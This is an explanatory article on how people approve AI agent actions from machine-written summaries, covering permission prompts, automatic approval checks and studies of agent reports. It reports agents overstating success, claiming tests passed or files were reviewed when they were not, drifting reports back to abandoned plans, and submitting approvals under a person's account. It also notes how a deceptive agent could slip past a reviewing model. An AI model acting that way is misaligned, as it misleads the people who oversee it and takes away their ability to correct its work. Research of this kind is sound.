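# Approving AI agent actions on the basis of machine-written summaries

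## What a person approves when an agent presents a summary

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents stop at some point and ask a person, the reviewer, to approve what they are about to do or have just done. The reviewer rarely looks at the work itself and instead reads a summary, which the agent has usually written. A summary here means any condensed text that a person bases the decision on.

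An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe an agent as a language model placed inside a control loop, with an interface to other software, a stored state and a set of permissions. In each round of the loop, the model writes a step, the surrounding software executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. If the model writes a command to delete a folder and the permissions allow it, the software deletes the folder.

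The surrounding software also keeps an action log, an automatic record of every action the agent took. Before acting, the agent writes a plan that states what it intends to do. Afterwards, it writes a report of what it did and what resulted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the log with the plan and the report across 5,851 recorded programming sessions. The log can be used to check both texts because the agent does not write it.

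### Before, during and after the work

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for approval at every stage of a task. In plan mode, the agent reads the user's files and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits until the user accepts the plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user accepts by choosing whether the agent will ask before each edit or an automatic check will review its actions instead. Accepting the plan can therefore also determine whether a person reviews the actions that follow.

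A permission prompt pauses the agent during its work until a person allows or refuses a single action. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle approvals and user input*, a request to run a command on the user's computer can include both the command and a description of it. The agent supplies both, but only the command takes effect, so someone who reads "remove old test files" and presses "allow" has agreed to the description, while the computer runs whatever the command contains. OpenAI's Codex asks before it edits files outside its workspace or runs commands that need the network, according to *Agent approvals & security*.

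When an agent finishes, the reviewer gets its report, often with a proposed code change to accept or reject. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers discussed this review of finished work more than any other part of oversight, and they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Several judged the finished work largely by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it, and some only skimmed the summary of changes.

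The balance between these stages is shifting. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026). In August, Anthropic began to start new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in a mode where a second model checks actions and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made the change because people caught few dangerous commands in its own tests. Where prompts become rarer, more depends on the plan and the report.

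An agent's summary can differ from what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the running text on the screen, the cart now held three items. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. The participant could have checked the live view of the browser, but the text already seemed to answer the question. The same system had filled the cart and written the text, and whatever went wrong in filling the cart did not show in the text.

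This was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the pizza task, and a missing side dish is a small matter. But the arrangement is the same when the action is a payment or a change to a company's database. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, helps explain why people accept it. It reports that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see. They also wanted to know whether an action matched their wishes and whether they could undo it, and they can't learn either from a sentence that only names the action.

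### False statements, material omissions and framing

Summaries can fail in different ways that need different remedies. The simplest failure is a false statement. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all 10 items were in place and everything worked end to end. When the developer tried the feature, it returned an error because the database lacked a required column.

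Some statements in a summary are unsupported but can't be shown to be false. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined by hand, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed that it had only searched through the test files and had not run any tests. The tests might have passed if the agent had run them, but the claim is still misleading because a reader takes it to mean that somebody checked. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) count both false and unsupported claims as unfaithful, and found at least one in 37.24% of 435 reports sampled from real programming sessions.

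An omission is material if it makes a summary unfair or inaccurate for the decision at hand, even if every sentence in the summary is true. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has an agent reconcile supplier invoices and tells it to send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. To see why the request should be refused, the reviewer has to know that the agent put raw invoice rows in the file several steps earlier.

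The word "material" matters because every summary omits almost everything. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median log listed 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Most of the omitted actions are routine, such as opening a file to see what is in it. Whether an omission is material depends on what the reviewer has to decide and what the user asked for. If the user had told the agent to send the auditor all the invoice data, the summary would hardly need to mention where report.csv came from.

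Framing is the choice of words and emphasis that can change a decision while the facts described stay the same. An agent asking to clean up a customer database could describe the result as keeping 388 of 400 records or as deleting 12 of them. The two descriptions are equivalent, yet a reviewer may well approve the first without pausing and hesitate over the second. Framing can also encourage caution. If a user has started Claude Code with the option to switch off nearly all permission checks, the button that accepts a plan and switches them off includes the words "BYPASS PERMISSIONS" in capitals. The capitals make the choice harder to miss without adding information.

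A checker who compares each sentence of a summary with the log will find the false statements. That comparison would miss the omission in the invoice request, because everything the request says is true. To find the omission, the checker has to start with the user's instructions and the earlier steps, then look for what the request leaves out. Both checks can miss the effect of framing, which can be seen when people who read different wordings of the same facts make different decisions.

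None of these faults requires an intention to deceive. Yang and colleagues describe a user who reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent re-examined its routine and found that the routine discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but it had stated the intended result as a fact.

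Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when an agent departed from its plan, the sequence of steps implied by its report tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work it had done. This could come from training that favours coherent stories, or from a tendency to build the report around the plan. The researchers say that their data cannot establish the cause and do not show intent. An approval process therefore has to check whether a report would lead a reviewer to the wrong decision, not only whether it is dishonest.

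### How far the comparison with ballots holds

Voters face a similar problem. A ballot measure can run to many pages of legal text, but on the ballot voters commonly see a short official description, called the ballot summary, under a headline called the ballot title. The writer often supports or opposes the measure, and may be its sponsor, the legislature that proposed it, or an elected official with a known position. People have challenged these texts in court and tested their wording in experiments, so there is experience to draw on.

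The likeness is strongest in the basic arrangement. A reader gives binding approval to something long on the basis of something short, and somebody else chose what the short text would contain. An agent has no office to win, so it is less obvious that it has a stake in the result. But Yang and colleagues point out that training may favour reports that sound finished, since an automated grader that takes claims of success at face value rewards them whether or not the work is done. They cite a simulator that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making it more accurate. This pressure could bias a summary in the same direction as a sponsor's interest would, though how strongly it acts on current agents is an open question.

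In other respects the reviewer is at a disadvantage compared with the voter. A voter decides on a given measure once, usually after weeks of public argument. Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Anthropic sells the automatic check that replaces these prompts and so has a reason to stress the burden, but its usage figures are consistent with that claim. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and only 3% of individual permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, which accounts for part of the gap. Still, the ballot comparison seems to fit a plan, which a person stops to read, better than it fits one of many permission prompts in a day.

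A person reviewing an agent's request also has no opposing side to point out what the summary leaves out. In a ballot campaign, opponents have every reason to publicise such omissions, and in many places they can ask a court to correct the summary before the vote. In the database case, the user learned the truth only by restarting the server. Yang and colleagues found that once a user challenged a false or unsupported claim, dealing with it took 4.3 further messages from the user on average, and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. The reviewer had to start the correction, and by then the action had usually happened.

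A plan also differs from a ballot summary because it describes actions that nobody has taken yet, whereas a ballot summary condenses an existing document that anyone can check it against. In the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover both a plan and a log, agents abandoned on average 27.7% of the steps they had stated. Some departures are sensible responses to what the agent finds along the way. Even so, a person who approves a plan is approving a forecast, and the developers who treated the plan as a substitute for the finished work relied on it too much.

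The reviewer has some advantages over a voter, who can only say yes or no to a ballot measure as printed. The reviewer can ask questions, edit the plan, refuse an action and give a reason, or approve one step but not the next. The reviewer can also consult the log, if the product displays it and there is time to read it.

### Why reviewers cannot simply read the log

One remedy for misleading summaries is to show the reviewer everything instead. Hossain and colleagues tested something close to this with 80 volunteers, divided among four designs of permission prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. People approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, and 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log in time order.

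The log helped, but people still let through about a third of the harmful requests, and their median decision time rose from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds. At a hundred prompts a day, that is over an hour of reading instead of less than half an hour. These tasks were also short, with at most 12 steps. The median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection was about five times as long, and a report that mentioned every action in it would be as long as the log. The reports they studied mentioned about one action in eleven.

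People also stop reading. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers as they used an agent to write a small program. The engineers studied the plan with some care, but their attention faded as the agent's output filled the screen, and one of them made the remark that gave the paper its title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the finished program contained. A study of four people in one company cannot establish how common this is, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in their larger study of the web-browsing agent, also found that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors overwhelmed the people reading it. A summary of the overall process, however, could hide mistakes in how the agent had carried it out.

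## Choosing which actions to put to a person

Nobody can read everything an agent does, so whoever sets up an approval process has to choose which actions a person sees. The rest are decided by rules, which allow or forbid an action outright, or by an automatic check, usually a second model that judges an action before it runs. For example, OpenAI says in *Running Codex safely* that, for its own use of Codex, it allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

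### Sorting actions by their consequences

Rules suit actions that call for the same answer every time. Claude Code lets the agent search a project's files without asking, because searching changes nothing. Its automatic mode also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the edits afterwards (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, March 2026). Users can also write deny rules, which Anthropic says block matching actions in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks.

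A rule works badly when harmless and harmful actions look alike. If an agent asks to run a script called cleanup.py, the name doesn't show which files the script deletes. Users may also write rules that are too loose. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote in advance stopped fewer unauthorised actions than either approving actions one by one or leaving the review to a model.

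Anthropic's automatic check covers actions that the rules don't decide. A second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, and makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. It reasons at length only if that decision is to block. Of 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff sessions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the second model because they could contain arguments that the user had already approved something. When the company included those explanations along with the results of earlier commands, the check did worse on its test cases. A person asked to approve a command, by contrast, often judges the agent's description of it.

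The easiest criterion for deciding which actions to put to a person is whether the user can undo them. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), Amazon's guidance for designers of approval requests, requires more effort to approve actions that could do more damage. If the agent runs a command repeatedly, the user can approve it once for the whole conversation. The user must explicitly approve or reject a release of new software to customers, even if they can return to the old version for 24 hours. To delete a single database permanently, the user must type a confirmation.

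It also matters whether an action's effects stay within the user's own environment. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but the same command aimed at a public site can leak it, so Anthropic's check includes the upload's destination. The cost of an action matters too. In one session at Anthropic, the agent queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The company could presumably have restarted the jobs, but it would have lost expensive computing time.

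The remaining criterion is how much the right answer depends on what the user wants. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and a reviewer could not tell which by inspecting the command.

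Anthropic's check has most trouble with actions that go beyond an agent's instructions. It missed 17% of 52 real examples. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September. Respondents said they most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. 65% said an agent should pause for changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should pause when instructions are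 ambiguous.

A person is needed when a mistake would be serious and the right answer depends on something only that person knows, such as which branches they meant. Danger alone is a weak reason to interrupt someone, because an automatic check can block a plainly destructive action that nobody asked for and leave the agent to find another way.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

If an agent also asks about everything else, people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Researchers call this approval fatigue, and it may partly explain why, in Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people would notice a harmful command.

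Anthropic used planted errors, which are known faults with no real effect, to measure how many a reviewer stops. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

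The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automatic check stopped 937, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

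Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the check alone. A second reviewer helps most by noticing different things from the first, but the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall catch rate, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too.

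The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's stayed flat. Sending people fewer prompts should therefore help, but it probably won't be enough if the prompts themselves stay the same, because even at the start testers approved roughly five in six dangerous commands. Anthropic didn't test people who see only the cases that a check passes on to them. They would see far fewer requests and might read them more carefully.

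The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may not have known what it would destroy. Someone protecting their own files might do better. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, so it provides little evidence about requests whose harm depends on the user's intentions.

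The testers saw commands, but many reviewers see only a summary, so we can't assume the 13.6% figure applies to them. A plain description might reveal a danger to someone who can't read commands, or it might leave the danger out. Conditions also matter. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did much better with only a short description, but judging requests was their whole task. The decline with repetition probably does apply to reviewers who see summaries, since people can tire of reading summaries just as they tire of reading commands.

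In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said that in their own work they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more without looking, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These self-reports can't show that awareness causes carelessness, but they suggest that a warning about risk won't by itself make people read more closely.

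Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. A gap remained at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

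The safety system selected these sessions, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. If the system flagged more harmless sessions under the automatic check, the share with serious harm would fall even if the check prevented nothing. Automatic mode was also optional at the time, and people who kept manual approval may have had riskier work. The result agrees with the tester study, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference the check caused.

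### What coding agents do by default

The main coding agents now differ in who answers permission requests by default. Anthropic first made automatic mode the default on certain subscription plans and has since extended that default beyond them. From version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor generally start in automatic mode. When the mode's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

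OpenAI's Codex still sends requests to the user by default. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, users of the desktop app must enable automatic review in the settings and then select it separately. Users of GitHub's Copilot must also choose a mode called assisted permissions, unless an administrator has made it the default. This mode became generally available on October 26 (GitHub, 2026). In it, a model lets clearly safe requests proceed and sends all others to the user, so Copilot asks about doubtful cases more readily than Claude Code does.

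### The case against automatic approval

Critics worry that this shift removes people from decisions they ought to make. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automated systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when something goes wrong. A developer who no longer sees routine commands may lose track of the work, and then has to judge an unusual action that the software couldn't resolve.

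Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make it easier for users to approve the next action without thinking. They base this argument on incentives and present the loop as a risk rather than a measured effect.

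A more immediate danger is that records will show a person's consent where no person decided. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where agents submitted approvals under a person's credentials. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that after the company began requiring someone other than the author to review each code change, 71 of the 263 changes it accepted had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. A process that uses automatic approval should at least label it as automatic. Cloudscape Design System includes the label "Approved automatically" for this purpose.

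Defenders of automatic approval can reply that the prompts achieve little. If people stop about one in seven dangerous commands, removing the prompts gives up less protection than it appears to. Frequent prompts also lead users to remove the protection themselves. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

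Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the other side less than their paper's title suggests. They recommend clear limits on what an agent may do alone, automated checks for matters that need no judgement, and review of related actions together instead of a prompt before every action. They also want people to practise the underlying work without AI and to rotate between tasks. These measures address the loss of skill, which Anthropic's tests left out. The number of dangerous commands stopped in one session doesn't measure whether a developer still understands the project a year later.

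The reply is also weak for users who read every request carefully. Anthropic itself called the check "arguably a regression" for them in March, because it sometimes misses what a careful person would catch. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, so builders can't assume that users who delegate more will look harder at the requests that remain. The evidence for automatic approval is good where commands are routine and the dangers are obvious. It is much weaker for actions that depend on what the user meant, and those should still go to a person.

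### Fewer and larger approvals

A person can get far fewer requests once rules and checks have dealt with the routine cases. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted someone. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

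Someone who receives three requests instead of 720 can spend several minutes on each. But that person has followed almost none of the work, and has to rely on each request to learn what led up to it. The reviewing agent's approvals don't guarantee that the earlier steps were sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or act within its permitted workspace, where the reviewing agent never checks its actions.

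Users reject plans far more often than single commands, although some rejections probably just mean that the user wants a change. But a plan may stand for hundreds of commands that the agent hasn't written yet, so a reviewer can't read them in full as they could a short command.

Larger requests aren't always better. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large changes, or changes across many files, difficult to review. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than once at the end. A sensible compromise is to group actions that serve one purpose and to stop before the first one that the user can't undo.

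Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It can copy and convert the records without asking, as long as the old database stays intact, and then ask once before deleting the old one. That single request replaces dozens of small ones and comes while a refusal can still prevent data loss. But if the summary in the request describes the copy as complete and omits that 12 of 400 records failed to convert, even a careful reviewer may approve the deletion.

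## Comparing a summary with the record of the agent's work

In the database example, a reviewer with access to the action log would have a good chance of finding the 12 missing records. The copying command would probably have printed how many records it converted, and the log would contain that output. But the reviewer would have to know where to look, and the easiest way to find out is to look up the summary's claims in the log one at a time.

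An agent's summary might include the sentence "I copied all the customer records and the new database is ready." The first claim describes an action, so the log should contain the command that copied the records. The second describes an outcome that copying alone doesn't establish, so the reviewer has to look for a check, such as a test query that the agent ran on the new database. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for thousands of reports, and their results depend a good deal on what they count.

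### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 programming sessions, of which 5,115 had both a log and a report they could compare. A language model divided the reports into about 20,600 claims. Of these, 62.7% were about something the agent had done, 32.0% were about an outcome, such as a bug being fixed, and 5.3% were claims that the agent had left something alone. If a claim included the name of a file or a command, a simple rule matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A language model judged the remaining claims, slightly more than half, which the rule couldn't place.

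The researchers then calculated omission, the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

If a log lists 20 actions and the claims refer to three of them, omission is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85. Mean omission across the sessions was 0.906. The researchers also gave each report to a language model without the log and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. The list's score, from 0 to 1, falls when it leaves out real actions or includes extra ones. The mean score was 0.202.

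Length explains much of these high omission rates. Each claim could match at most one action, so a report with the median four claims about a session with the median 59 actions would have an omission rate of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, even if every claim were true and well chosen. The median omission rate was 0.949, just above that minimum. The mean is lower because some sessions had short logs. Under this method, a claim such as "updated the date format in 12 files" counts as mentioning one edit and omitting eleven.

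The reconstruction score has a similar limit. Someone who correctly names four of the 59 actions in a log, and nothing else, scores 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13. The median score was 0.143.

An agent could improve both numbers by listing every file it opened, without making the summary more useful. The omission rate is also a weak indicator of the quality of the work, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. It is more useful to ask which omissions matter, a question courts also face when they review ballot summaries.

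### Omissions that could change a decision

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, recorded agents at work on 37 coding tasks. A language model picked out facts about the state of the work, such as failed attempts, remaining risks and decisions, and turned them into 4,799 questions. The model then answered the questions. It scored 52.0% using only the agents' reports, 73.6% using everything the agents had displayed in the terminal window, and 92.7% using the full record, which included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

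A reviewer wouldn't need all of these facts, so the researchers had two models independently label 200 of the questions as relevant or irrelevant to supervising the work. On the 125 scored questions that both models labeled relevant, the reports supported only 55.3% of the answers, compared with 91.4% for the full record. The gap also remained in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, so failed work doesn't fully explain the incomplete reports.

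One task involved Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent found that its change could cause a server error on sites with certain customised user accounts. If someone changed their password and opened the site on another device, they might see the error instead of being logged out normally. The agent's reports didn't convey this, though someone deciding whether to release the change would surely want to know.

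Most of the gap came from facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail. Two people examined 195 facts that the model had failed to recover from the reports. One estimated that such facts made up 55% of the gap, and that facts the reports didn't mention at all made up 42%. The other estimated 59% and 34%. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program but didn't explain that the agent had written two test scripts, or what each one tested.

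When the researchers added a bare mention of a fact to reports with this fault, the scores didn't improve. Adding the supporting evidence instead raised scores 19 points above those for a bare mention. The researchers chose that evidence knowing the correct answers, so an agent choosing its own would probably gain less. Even so, a reviewer who only checks whether a report mentions testing will accept many reports that don't explain what the tests covered. The study had no human readers, and the same model wrote and answered most of the questions. The scores estimate what a careful reader could learn from a report, and a busy reviewer may well learn less.

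Some summaries leave out how much of the job the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, for instance in a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as read if the agent's transcript contained even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although the full set of files was short enough for its model to handle at once.

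The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. Of the 774 reviews that were incomplete, agents falsely claimed complete coverage in 52.8%, left the gap undisclosed in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

The mix of false claims and omissions varied between models. Claude Opus 5 falsely reported complete coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews, but it never simply failed to mention a gap. Grok-4.6 falsely reported complete coverage in about 10% of its incomplete reviews and failed to mention the gap in 66%. A reviewer who compared each sentence with the log would catch most of the misleading reports from Claude Opus 5 but few of those from Grok-4.6.

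### Reports that return to the plan

An agent can abandon the plan that the reviewer approved and still write a report that resembles it. Comparing the report with the plan is therefore not a reliable substitute for comparing it with the record of the agent's work.

To measure this drift towards the plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types. They calculated the share of the report's steps that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Suppose an agent planned to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but read another file instead of running the tests. If its report describes an edit followed by a test run, both steps appear in the plan but only the edit appears in the log, so the score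 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median score was exactly zero and 38.7% of scores were positive, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. The score rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), and adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed this.

Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, the report can't share anything with the plan that it doesn't also share with the log, so the score can't be positive. A departure from the plan makes a positive score possible but doesn't guarantee one. In the sessions with the largest departures, the reports usually matched the plan more closely than the log. The measure is also coarse, because a report with four claims can receive only a few different scores.

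The finding is strong enough to rule out comparing the agent's report with its plan as a substitute for checking the log. The two may agree only because the agent repeated itself. To know whether the agent carried out a planned step, a reviewer has to find that step in the log.

### False and unsupported claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count the claims that the logs didn't support. They checked 99 of the language model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 55 of them. Given how often they and the model each judged a claim to be supported, they would have agreed on about 45 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.185, which is too low to rely on the model's verdicts.

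The model was also lenient, accepting 37 claims that failed the human check and rejecting only seven that passed. Its estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported is therefore probably too low, and the researchers draw no conclusions from it. The failed validation matters less for their omission figure, because a model that matches claims to actions too generously would understate omission. But the study can't establish how often agents' reports are false.

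Yang and colleagues' estimate that 37.24% of reports contain an unfaithful claim is more reliable, because people made the judgements. They drew a random sample of 500 sessions, which yielded 435 usable reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and the log, and another verified the result. To call a claim unfaithful, they needed evidence against it or had to identify what it asserted beyond the record. The lack of a test alone wasn't enough. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

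The true share in the sample could be higher, because some claims remained unresolved and the researchers may have overlooked others. The sessions come from developers who published their logs and worked on public projects, so the rate inside companies could differ.

The researchers used a separate collection to find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make. They started from problems that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* had classed as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted or corrected the error. They sorted 339 claims into four categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in more than one.

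| Category | Share of claims | What goes wrong |
|---|---:|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The report announces a result that the work doesn't achieve |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The report gives a wrong number, action or check result |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The report states an unproven cause as a fact, or a wrong technical rule |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The report credits real evidence to the wrong source, item or version |

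These shares describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so they can't be applied to the random sample. Overstated success is probably overrepresented, because users soon notice that a promised feature doesn't work but may never discover that an agent's explanation of a bug was wrong.

In one case of overstated success, a user wanted an agent to resolve conflicts in a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before accepting it. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's own copy, which the pull request took its code from. The user saw that the conflicts were still there and objected.

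Another agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The log did contain a successful health check, but the version number in it was an older one. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and that the build of the new one hadn't started. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to compare the version number in the health check with the version that contained the fix, as well as confirm that the check had succeeded.

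### Descriptions of code changes

Studies of pull requests, where researchers can compare the agent's description of a change with the code, give a more favourable picture. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 accepted pull requests from agents with 5,081 from people. They used language models to score how close each description was in meaning to the code change. On one measure, the mean was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. They concluded that agents' descriptions were generally coherent with the code.

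The scores are some evidence that agents describe the right subject, but they don't measure whether individual statements are true. A description that mentions adding a safety check would probably score about the same if the agent had removed one instead. Most scores from that model also fell between 0.9 and 1, which makes it hard to tell good descriptions from bad ones. The study covered only accepted pull requests, so it excluded any that reviewers rejected for having misleading descriptions.

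Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, included rejected pull requests and looked for more specific mismatches. Their score is based on whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. It flagged 406 of 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7%. But among 600 pull requests they labelled by hand, it flagged only 55% of the clearly mismatched ones, so the true rate is probably higher.

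Of 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions sorted by hand, 45.4% claimed changes that the code didn't contain, 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or incomplete text. An understated description can be accurate in what it includes but omit the part of the change that most needs review.

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This gap does not by itself show that reviewers catch bad descriptions, because more than half of the flagged requests came from GitHub's Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. A reviewer would reject an empty change whatever its description said, and some of the Copilot requests were probably unfinished drafts, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and "work in progress" labels.

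Agents may also describe single steps better than whole tasks. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents' messages about individual commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request, matched the code better than people's did (0.72 against 0.68 on a similarity scale). Agents' descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less well than people's did (0.86 against 0.88). Both differences are small, and the second comparison can't detect an error that appears in both the commit messages and the description.

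The low rate of mismatched pull requests is consistent with the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found. A description of a code change mostly covers what is visible in the code, while a work report also covers test results, deployments and whether a problem is solved. Yang's team also checked individual claims, which can reveal one false statement in an otherwise accurate report.

### Asking agents for more accurate reports

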